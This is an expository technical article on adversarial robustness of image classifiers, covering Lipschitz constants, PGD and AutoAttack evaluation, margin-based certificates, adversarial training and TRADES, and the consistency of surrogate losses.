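# Adversarial training, TRADES and local Lipschitz behaviour: what is measured and what is proved

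## Lipschitz constants, attacks and certificates

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a score for each possible class. In the early 2010s researchers found that a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice could make a classifier return the wrong class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues approached it as a security problem, and Szegedy and colleagues named the altered input an adversarial example. Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation. They treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how much each one could amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were very large. Such a bound is called a Lipschitz constant.

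The best-known remedies are applied during training. Adversarial training (AT) trains the network on the most harmful perturbed version of each image that an attack can find. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the difference between the network's predictions on an image and on its worst nearby perturbation. With either method, the network's outputs change less under small input changes than an ordinary network's do. How fast the outputs can still change near a given image is a separate question from whether anyone can prove a limit on that rate, and both require a few definitions.

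### The perturbation ball, the logits and the margin

The size of a perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original, is usually measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. All images within a distance ε of an original x form the perturbation ball around x, and ε is the perturbation radius. A classifier is robust at x for a given ε if it gives every image in the ball the same class as x.

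On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually take ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, each of the 3,072 values can change by up to about 0.031. A perturbation that changes every value by the full amount has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so the same radius allows different perturbations in the two norms.

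The logits are the scores from the network's last layer. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) omits it and computes guarantees on the logits. The margin at x is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the network classifies x correctly and zero on the decision boundary, so an attack on x searches the ball for a point where the margin is negative.

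### How an attack searches the ball

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. It starts from a random point in the ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value changes. For an ℓ∞ ball it keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. That step may leave the ball, so the attack then projects the image back: any value that has strayed more than ε from its original returns to the limit. In symbols,

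x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign ∇ Loss(x(t), y) ],

where y is the correct label and Π is the projection. The attack repeats this for a set number of rounds, often from several random starts, and succeeds if it reaches an image that the network misclassifies.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much a PGD search might miss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They also acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist, so these results do not guarantee that a network is robust.

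Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how often PGD had fallen short in practice. PGD uses a fixed step size, its loss tends to level off after a few iterations however many remain, and it does not adjust when progress stalls. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

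AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. One version of Auto-PGD maximises the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class). The other maximises a loss built from ratios of logit differences, targeting nine wrong classes in turn. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. All settings are fixed in advance, so a tester cannot weaken the attack by tuning it badly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

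The original TRADES network for CIFAR-10 shows the effect of that last rule. At ε = 0.031, its robust accuracy was 55.28%, 53.10%, 53.45% and 59.43% under the four attacks separately, and 53.08% under all four together. Its developers had reported 56.43%. Published figures like this one were upper limits on robust accuracy, and across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack's stronger search lowered all but one of them, 13 by more than ten percentage points.

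### Global and local Lipschitz constants

Let F be the function from images to logits, and choose one norm for inputs and one for outputs. F is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The smallest L that works for all pairs is the global Lipschitz constant. The local Lipschitz constant over a region, such as the perturbation ball around one image, is the smallest L that works for all pairs inside that region. The norms belong to the definition. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, uses the ℓ2 norm on both sides, whereas work on ℓ∞ attacks needs ℓ∞ for the input, and the two conventions give different numbers for the same network.

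Taken literally, "locally Lipschitz" is a very low bar. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers is Lipschitz, attention layers excepted, whatever its training. So a network trained by AT or TRADES has a finite local constant, and so does the fragile network it replaces. What can differ is the size of the constant, and whether anyone knows it. (The predicted class itself jumps at the decision boundary and so cannot be Lipschitz. The term always refers to the scores.)

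The local Lipschitz constant is more useful than the global one. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observe that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between classes. Its global constant reflects only these sharp changes. For example, a function that rises by 1 over a distance of 0.01 and is flat elsewhere has a global constant of at least 100 but a local constant of 0 almost everywhere. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those derived from global constants.

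For a single differentiable output g, such as the difference between two logits, the local Lipschitz constant in the ℓp norm over a convex region equals the largest gradient in the region, measured in the dual norm ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Because the region is convex, the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The change in g between the points is the gradient's component along this line, added up over the line. By Hölder's inequality, each small step changes g by at most the step's ℓp length times the gradient's ℓq norm, so the total change is at most the ℓp distance between the points times the largest ℓq norm along the line. No smaller constant works, because at the point where the gradient is largest, a tiny step in the most effective direction changes g at that rate.

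The dual of the ℓ2 norm is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every pixel value by ε at once, each in the harmful direction, so to first order the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives.

Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the logits piecewise linear, with kinks where no gradient exists. *LipBaB* (2021) explains that the Lipschitz constant is still given by the largest gradient norm over the differentiable points.

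### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

Suppose the network classifies x correctly, and let g be the correct class's logit minus some other class's logit. If g changes at a rate of at most L within a ball of radius R around x, then for every perturbation δ in that ball

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x)/L, so no perturbation below that size can raise the other class's score above the correct one's. Repeating the argument for every other class and taking the smallest result gives a radius within which the label cannot change. If one L covers all the differences, this radius is the margin divided by L. The radius cannot exceed R, because the bound L holds only within distance R of x. Hein and Andriushchenko proved this in 2017 with the gradient norm in place of L. They left the choice of R open, since a larger ball permits a larger radius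 but usually contains steeper gradients.

Many papers give L for the whole vector of logits instead of for differences between logits. The certified radius then needs a correction factor, because the correct logit can fall while its rival rises. In the ℓ2 norm, the gap between them can shrink √2 times as fast as the vector moves, so Tsuzuku and colleagues certify a radius equal to the margin divided by √2·L. In the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is 2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) includes a proof that these factors are the best possible when only L is known about the network.

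Suppose a network gives an image of a cat logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, and it has been proved that, within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.06, the cat–dog difference changes at a rate of at most 40 and the cat–ship difference at a rate of at most 125. The prediction cannot switch to dog within 2/40 = 0.05, or to ship within 5/125 = 0.04, so the certified radius is 0.04. This is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), so no attack within that radius can succeed on this image. Ship sets the limit even though dog has the second-highest score, because the cat–ship difference can shrink much faster.

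Multiplying all the logits by ten makes them 60, 40 and 10. The differences become 20 and 50, and the rates become 400 and 1,250. Every Lipschitz constant is ten times larger, but both radii are unchanged, as they must be, since the network still assigns every image to the same class. The softmax probability of "cat" does change, from about 88% to within a few billionths of 100%.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in the other direction in *Pay attention to your loss*. Dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. They also trained a network whose constant is at most 1 by construction to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so a small L is compatible with memorising noise. A large margin does not ensure robustness by itself either, since an ordinary network can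 have a large margin at an input and lose it within a tiny distance. Any comparison of measured constants between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one needs to include the margins, because training can lower L simply by shrinking the logits.

The scale of the logits can also weaken an attack. When the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack's ratio loss to stay the same when the logits are rescaled.

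The margin certificate is a closed-form guarantee, a formula that turns known quantities into a radius valid against every possible attack. For a linear classifier, everything in the formula is known, and the radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network, one forward pass gives the margin, but the Lipschitz constant L is hard to compute. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) cites a proof that exact computation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for networks in general. Upper bounds on L are easier to get but often far too high. Even an exact L can give too small a radius, as *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) notes, because the formula assumes that the network changes at its worst rate all the way to the boundary.

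### What a search can establish

If a search finds two points in the ball between which the output changes at a rate of 25, the local constant is at least 25. It could be 80 if the search missed a steeper pair. Similarly, an attack that finds a misclassified image in the ball proves that the network is not robust there, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Searches can therefore underestimate the local constant and overestimate robustness, but never the reverse, so they cannot guarantee that a network is robust.

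| Quantity | What a search gives | What a guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz constant | a lower bound | an upper bound |
| Worst loss in the ball | a lower bound | an upper bound |
| Smallest adversarial perturbation | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Robust accuracy | an upper bound | a lower bound |

The second row applies to adversarial training itself. Its inner step is a search, so, as Brau and colleagues put it, the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Reducing that lower bound does not by itself give an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

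A value of L found by search does not make the certificate valid, because a search gives only a lower bound on the true local constant. As Tsuzuku and colleagues set out, the margin divided by a proved upper bound on L is at most the margin divided by the true local constant, which is at most the smallest adversarial perturbation (leaving aside the √2). Replacing the true constant with a lower bound makes the quotient larger, possibly larger than that perturbation. With a margin of 2, a searched constant of 25 suggests a safe radius of 0.08. If the true constant is 80, the formula supports only 0.025, and an attack at 8/255 (about 0.031) may well succeed. In their own experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the constants from the largest gradients they could find, and they acknowledged that the last inequality no longer held.

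Claims of robustness differ in strength. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An estimated radius comes from a formula with an unproved constant. The best-known example is the CLEVER score, which Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, class as an estimate rather than a certificate. The score can be too high or too low. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the network's answer is correct throughout the ball. Images for which the proof method is inconclusive count as failures, so a low certified figure can reflect either a weak proof method or a weak network.

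The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the empirical one, and the two are occasionally close. Croce and Hein tested a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that its developers had trained to make its robustness provable. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% and the proved lower bound was 93.32%, which leaves about 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. For the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST by AT, AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 88.50%, but there is no proved lower bound.

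## What the two training objectives penalise

AT and TRADES both minimise a loss at the worst point an attack can find in the perturbation ball. Neither objective contains a Lipschitz constant, so any smoothness is a side effect. Which quantity training smooths, and how strongly, depends on the form of the loss.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote AT as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

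minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over images x and labels y. The inner maximum is over the attacker's perturbations, and the outer minimum is over the weights the trainer can choose. In practice, the trainer perturbs each batch of images with a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. In this version, the network trains only on perturbed images.

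Mądry and colleagues pointed out that a small value of this objective would guarantee robustness, because the loss would then be small for every allowed perturbation. With cross-entropy, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so no other class can outrank it. The network is therefore robust at an image if the true inner maximum there is below log 2. However, PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

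### The linear case

For a linear classifier nobody needs to search, because the inner maximum has a formula. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked it out for logistic regression with labels y = +1 and −1. The score is w·x + b, the margin is m = y(w·x + b), and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ. In an ℓ∞ ball, the worst δ therefore lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore exactly

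log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

For a ball in another ℓp norm, Hölder's inequality gives a drop of ε‖w‖q, where ℓq is the dual norm. That dual norm is also the Lipschitz constant of the score, so in the linear case AT does train against the Lipschitz constant. (The formula printed in the 2014 paper multiplies the penalty by the label, which would reward large weights on one of the two classes. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) notes the asymmetry and corrects it.)

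The drop can be large even when each weight is small, because it adds up over all the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The worst-case perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

The worst-case loss resembles ℓ1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. In AT, though, the norm is inside the loss, so the strength of the penalty depends on how well the classifier is doing. Differentiating the loss with respect to ‖w‖₁ gives ε times 1/(1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖₁)). The second factor is 0.5 when the worst-case margin is zero and about 0.007 when it is 5. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the penalty can fade once the model is confident enough, but need not, and that it makes underfitting worse in a model that already underfits. On MNIST, AT worked well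 for them with ε = 0.25, whereas first-layer weight decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept training error above 5%.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* disputes the claim that the penalty fades. For the same logistic regression, it gives a simple case where a perfect boundary is available but the penalty does not disappear by itself as one would want.

Whether the AT objective limits the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst-case margins m − ε‖w‖₁. If they are positive on every training image, doubling w and b doubles them and lowers the loss, but also doubles ‖w‖₁. The objective then does not limit the Lipschitz constant. Training instead increases the ratio of margin to norm, which is the distance to the decision boundary. If ε is so large that many worst-case margins stay negative, the penalty on ‖w‖₁ remains strong and smaller weights reduce the loss. So even where the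 mathematics is exact, AT can produce a robust classifier with a growing Lipschitz constant.

### First order for a network

For a deep network, the same calculation works approximately when the perturbation is small. The loss at x + δ is roughly the loss at x plus δ·∇Loss(x), where the gradient is with respect to the image. Maximising over the ball gives

Loss(x) + ε ‖∇Loss(x)‖q.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and explained what it implies for training. Their penalty has a weight of ε/2 because they analysed the older method, which averages the loss on clean and attacked images. Training on attacked images alone gives a weight of ε. With ℓ2 attacks and the averaged loss, the result closely matches double backpropagation, a 1991 method whose inventors hoped that less sensitive networks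 would generalise better.

The penalty falls on the gradient of the loss, whereas a margin certificate needs the gradients of the differences between logits. Write z for the logits and p for the softmax probabilities. For cross-entropy the two are related by

∇Loss = Σ p_k ∇(z_k − z_y), summed over the wrong classes k.

The loss gradient weights the slope of each logit difference by the probability of the wrong class. For the earlier image of a cat, the probabilities of dog and ship are about 0.12 and 0.006. The cat–ship difference determined the certified radius, but each unit of its slope adds only about a twentieth as much to the loss gradient as a unit of slope in the cat–dog difference. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes every slope ten times steeper, but it reduces the penalty almost to zero because the probabilities of the wrong classes nearly vanish.

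AT measures the loss at the attacked image, where the network is usually less confident than at the original. The full objective's penalty therefore shrinks more slowly than this approximation suggests, but it still shrinks. If a two-class margin is 12 at the image and never falls below 6 anywhere in the ball, the worst-case loss is at most about 0.0025, and making the margin flatter can barely reduce it.

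### From robust error to TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the error rate instead of the loss. They considered two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a classifier that answers with the sign of a score f(x). The robust error is the share of examples for which some point in the ball gets the wrong label. An example can fail this test by being wrong already, or by being right but within ε of the decision boundary. Hence

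robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Reducing one part can increase the other. In an example from the TRADES paper, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into pieces of length ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 100%, because a perturbation of size ε can move any point into a piece with the other label. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures.

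Error rates jump and have no useful gradient, so training needs a smoother surrogate loss φ in their place. Zhang and colleagues required φ to be classification-calibrated, which means that, at any input where one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign costs strictly more on average than the best score. The logistic and hinge losses both qualify. Their Theorem 3.1 also requires φ(0) to be at least 1. With β for the weight they write as 1/λ, it states that for every distribution and every f,

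R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E max φ( β f(x) f(x′) ).

R_rob is the robust error, R*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier could have, R_φ is the average surrogate loss, and R*_φ is the minimum of R_φ. The maximum is over x′ in the ball around x. The function ψ depends only on φ, and for the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ.

The proof bounds the two parts of the error separately. The standard theory of calibrated losses bounds the excess natural error by the ψ⁻¹ term. For the boundary error, if the decision boundary passes within ε of x, then some x′ in the ball has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0 and φ(f(x)f(x′)) ≥ 1. At all other inputs, φ is at least 0. The maximum of φ over the ball, averaged over examples, is therefore at least the share of examples within ε of the boundary.

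Theorem 3.2 also shows that the bound is tight for losses that tend to zero as the score grows. For any target value of the left-hand side, there exist a distribution, a classifier and a β for which the two sides of the bound are arbitrarily close. The bound therefore cannot be improved for all cases at once, but the theorem does not establish how tight it is for a given network on photographs.

For training, Zhang and colleagues dropped ψ⁻¹ and minimised

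E [ φ( f(x) y ) + max φ( β f(x) f(x′) ) ].

The second term checks that the scores at x and x′ share a sign. It is close to zero when the scores are 10 and 2, so it does little to keep them close together. The version for more than two classes, which its inventors describe as a heuristic extension, behaves differently:

E [ CE( p(x), y ) + β · max D( p(x), p(x′) ) ].

CE is the cross-entropy, and β now multiplies the penalty from outside. The paper writes D as a cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, but the released code uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k), as Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) point out in *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers*. The KL divergence is zero only when the two sets are the same, so this penalty does act on any difference between them.

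TRADES training follows the pattern of AT, except that the attack starts from x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The noise is needed because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when x′ = x, so its gradient is also zero and the attack would never move. The algorithm then takes K projected sign-gradient steps that increase the divergence between p(x) and p(x′), without using the label, and updates the weights to reduce the sum of the two terms. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.031, a step size of 0.007 and K = 10.

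The experiments used a small network trained on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Both were attacked with PGD. Accuracies are in per cent.

| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 99.38 | 92.18 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
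| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack gets worse as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of accuracy under attack and loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and loses 2. A larger TRADES network with β = 6 reached 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. AutoAttack later reduced the TRADES network's accuracy under attack to 53.08%. With β = 10,000, Helland and VanHoudnos got a network that classified every image as a ship, which made its predictions perfectly robust but useless.

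### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty has no first-order term, because the divergence has its minimum at δ = 0. To find the second-order term, let Δz_k be the change in logit k. Substituting the softmax formula gives the exact expression

KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) = log Σ p_k exp(Δz_k) − Σ p_k Δz_k.

When we expand the exponential, the first-order terms cancel, leaving half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability at x. Helland and VanHoudnos write the same quantity with a Fisher information matrix. Their approximation to the TRADES penalty is βε²/2 times the squared norm of a weighted Jacobian (the Jacobian is the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs). AT's first-order penalty uses only the gradient of the loss for the correct label, whereas the TRADES approximation covers changes in all the outputs.

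The weighting matters a great deal when the network is confident. With two classes, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared change in the margin, and p(1 − p) is tiny when p is near 1. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9999 at an image and 0.99 at the worst point in the ball. The margin falls from 9.2 to 4.6, and if the worst point is 8/255 away in the ℓ∞ norm, the margin has a local Lipschitz constant of at least 147. The KL divergence is only 0.0095. The same change in the margin, starting from an even split, would give a KL divergence of 1.62, about 170 times as large. TRADES thus limits changes in the probabilities, but limits changes in the logits only where the network is unsure.

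Helland and VanHoudnos claim more than this. In Proposition 3.1, they assume a bound on the weighted Jacobian throughout a region and conclude that the probabilities are Lipschitz there, with a constant that follows from the bound. They then extend the conclusion to the logits because softmax is 1-Lipschitz. This extension is invalid because a 1-Lipschitz softmax means that small changes in the logits cause small changes in the probabilities, and the extension needs the converse. For example, adding the same steep function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The calculation above shows that the margin can also change a lot while the probabilities change little.

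Their experiments suggest that the Taylor expansions capture only part of what the full methods do. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with AT, with TRADES, and with explicit penalties derived from the first- and second-order expansions, then attacked each network using 50-step PGD with up to ten restarts. The penalised networks were more robust than ordinary ones but less robust than those trained by AT or TRADES, and they had the lowest clean accuracy. Training lasted only 15 epochs, and the second-order penalty was an upper bound on the true expansion, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

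### When adversarial training does limit the logits

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) applies AT directly to the logits by replacing cross-entropy in the attack with the ℓq distance between the clean and perturbed logits. A ReLU network is exactly linear on each of many small regions of the input space. If the whole perturbation ball fits inside one region, a perturbation δ changes the logits by J δ, where J is the Jacobian at x. The largest such change has size ε times the operator norm of J, which is the most that J can stretch a vector of length 1. This operator norm is the local Lipschitz constant of the logits on the ball.

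Their Theorem 1 also covers the search for the maximum. As the step size tends to infinity, PGD on this loss becomes the power method, a standard algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose to find the direction the matrix stretches most. Under these conditions, AT is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the power method's estimate of the operator norm. For ℓ∞ perturbations and ℓ2 distances between logits, computing that norm is NP-hard even for a single fixed matrix, so the estimate can be too low.

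Practical AT meets none of these conditions, since it uses cross-entropy, moderate steps and a ball that crosses many linear regions. Roth and colleagues therefore tested how well the correspondence holds in practice. They trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and computed the singular values of the Jacobian of its next-to-last layer at 200 test images and their perturbed versions. These values measure how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. AT reduced them substantially, and so did a penalty on the largest singular value at each training image. A penalty on the norms of the weight matrices, which bounds the global Lipschitz constant, had almost no effect. Under a ten-step attack, the network trained with the singular-value penalty was as robust as the adversarially trained one.

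Around test images, the adversarially trained network also stayed nearly linear out to roughly the radius used in training, and its largest singular value stayed low along both random and adversarial directions. Around random points that were not images, AT did not change the size of the linear regions. This is good evidence that AT flattens networks near the data. Each singular value describes only one point, though, so it does not rule out a steeper point elsewhere in the ball.

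### Where the guarantee goes missing

TRADES could certify some labels if we knew the true maximum of its KL divergence over the ball around an image. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities sum to at most the square root of twice their KL divergence. If the maximum were 0.02, the probabilities could change by at most √0.04 = 0.2 in total, so the gap between the top two classes could shrink by at most 0.2. If the gap started above 0.2, no allowed perturbation could change the label.

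Training does not establish the premise. PGD gives only the largest divergence it finds, so if that is 0.02, the divergence could still be much larger elsewhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studies some TRADES runs where PGD fails in this way. The objective also averages over images, so the mean divergence could be 0.02 even if one image in a hundred had a divergence of 2.

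Even a true maximum would apply only to the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test sets, and suggested that, away from the training data, a network's gradients may return towards what they were before training.

The premise also would not make the network locally Lipschitz with a useful constant, because it limits the total change across the ball but not how steep that change is. The whole change of 0.2 could take place over a distance of 0.0001, a rate of 2,000. The network would then keep its label but have a very large local Lipschitz constant. Robustness requires a bound on the total change, and a small Lipschitz constant is one way to get it.

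Zhang and colleagues checked Theorem 3.1 numerically. They trained a network to separate handwritten 1s from 3s with the hinge loss and compared the two sides of the inequality on test data. The sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007 at four settings of β, a gap they described as very small. But the robust error on the left was only about 0.006, so the upper bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounded. They also estimated the worst case on the right with 20 steps of PGD, so their figure for the upper bound may be below its true value.

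### Objections to the surrogate losses

In *THAT*, Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) object that the tightness result covers only problems with two classes. They found TRADES unstable on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They argue that this is because the KL divergence sums over all the classes, so hundreds of very unlikely ones dominate it.

The first point is right but understated, because the penalty in the released code is no longer an upper bound on the boundary error at all. If two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at the image, and 0.49 and 0.51 at a perturbed version, the label changes and the boundary error counts a full failure, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. The explanation for ImageNet is less convincing. The derivative of the divergence with respect to a logit of the perturbed image is the difference between that class's probabilities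 at the two images, so a class that is very unlikely at both has almost no influence. Many such classes could add up on images where the network spreads its probability widely.

A more general objection, which also applies to AT, is that minimising a convex surrogate loss need not minimise the robust error. A surrogate loss is consistent for the robust error if driving the loss to its minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum, and calibrated if this holds at each input separately. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that no convex loss on the margin is calibrated in this sense, which rules out the logistic loss. The problem arises at inputs where both labels are equally likely. There, a convex loss φ averages ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) at a score of α, which is never less than φ(0), so a score of zero is optimal. But zero lies on the decision boundary, so a classifier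 that scores zero throughout the ball is wrong for both labels, whereas one that always predicts "positive" is wrong for only one. In this case, a function that is perfectly flat and not robust at all minimises the loss.

The corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves the corresponding result for linear models. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extends it to networks with one hidden layer and to the worst case of a convex loss over the ball, which is the form AT uses. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends it further, to all measurable functions. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that minimising the usual losses may not reduce the robust error. They also showed that calibration does not imply consistency here, which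 refuted a claim in Bao and colleagues' original paper and led to the corrigendum.

Bao and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that convex losses can be calibrated if the data satisfy Massart's noise condition, which keeps the probability of each label away from one half. The condition is plausible for CIFAR-10 because most of its photographs show a recognisable object, although nobody can check it for every possible image. Theorem 3.1 also holds despite the objection, since an upper bound close to zero forces the robust error close to zero whether or not the loss is calibrated. This is less useful on CIFAR-10, where networks trained by either method still misclassify a large share of images under attack and the bound is far from zero.

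*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that AT with two classes is consistent if and only if the lowest average loss on an input whose labels are equally likely is strictly less than φ(0), the loss at a score of zero. No convex loss meets this condition, because the two values are always equal. The condition does hold for a loss that stays at 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 and then stays there. On an input with equally likely labels, a confident answer has an average loss of ½ under this function, while a score of zero has a loss of 1. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) addresses how fast the robust error falls as the loss falls, which earlier results had left open.

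Losses with stronger theoretical support may also work better in practice. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, designed a family of smooth adversarial losses and proved bounds that link the loss to the robust error for a given class of models. According to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), which covers the same losses, training with them outperformed TRADES under attack and gave substantially better clean accuracy. The bounds apply to the true worst-case loss, so combining them with a PGD estimate from training does not certify the finished network.

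## Lipschitz constants measured by attack

The training objectives give reason to expect that AT and TRADES flatten a network near its training images, but they don't predict how flat it will be near new ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured flatness near CIFAR-10 test images with the kind of gradient search that finds adversarial examples. The average local Lipschitz constant they found was 425.71 for an ordinary network, 26.23 for one trained by AT and 13.05 for one trained by TRADES with β = 6.

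Yang and colleagues made these measurements as part of an argument that robustness need not reduce accuracy on the usual image datasets, because a classifier can in principle be accurate, robust and locally Lipschitz on them. In practice, networks trained to be robust usually lose accuracy on clean images, and earlier work, including the TRADES paper, had suggested that this loss might be unavoidable.

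### A classifier built from distances

Their proof constructs such a classifier. Suppose there are two classes, and every positive input lies at least 2r away from every negative one, a condition called r-separation. Write d(x, positive) for the distance from x to the nearest positive input, and d(x, negative) likewise. The score is

f(x) = [ d(x, negative) − d(x, positive) ] / 2r.

If x moves by a distance t, each of the two distances changes by at most t, so the score changes by at most t/r and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For a positive input, the distance to its own class is zero and the distance to the other class is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Likewise, the score is at most −1 for a negative input.

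Robustness follows from these facts by Lemma 4.1. In the two-class case, the lemma is the margin certificate with a margin of at least 1 and L = 1/r, so a score with the right sign at x keeps that sign at every point less than r from x. Theorem 4.2 shows that every r-separated distribution has a classifier that labels every input correctly and keeps that label under every perturbation smaller than r. When there are more than two classes, this classifier returns the class whose nearest member is closest to the input.

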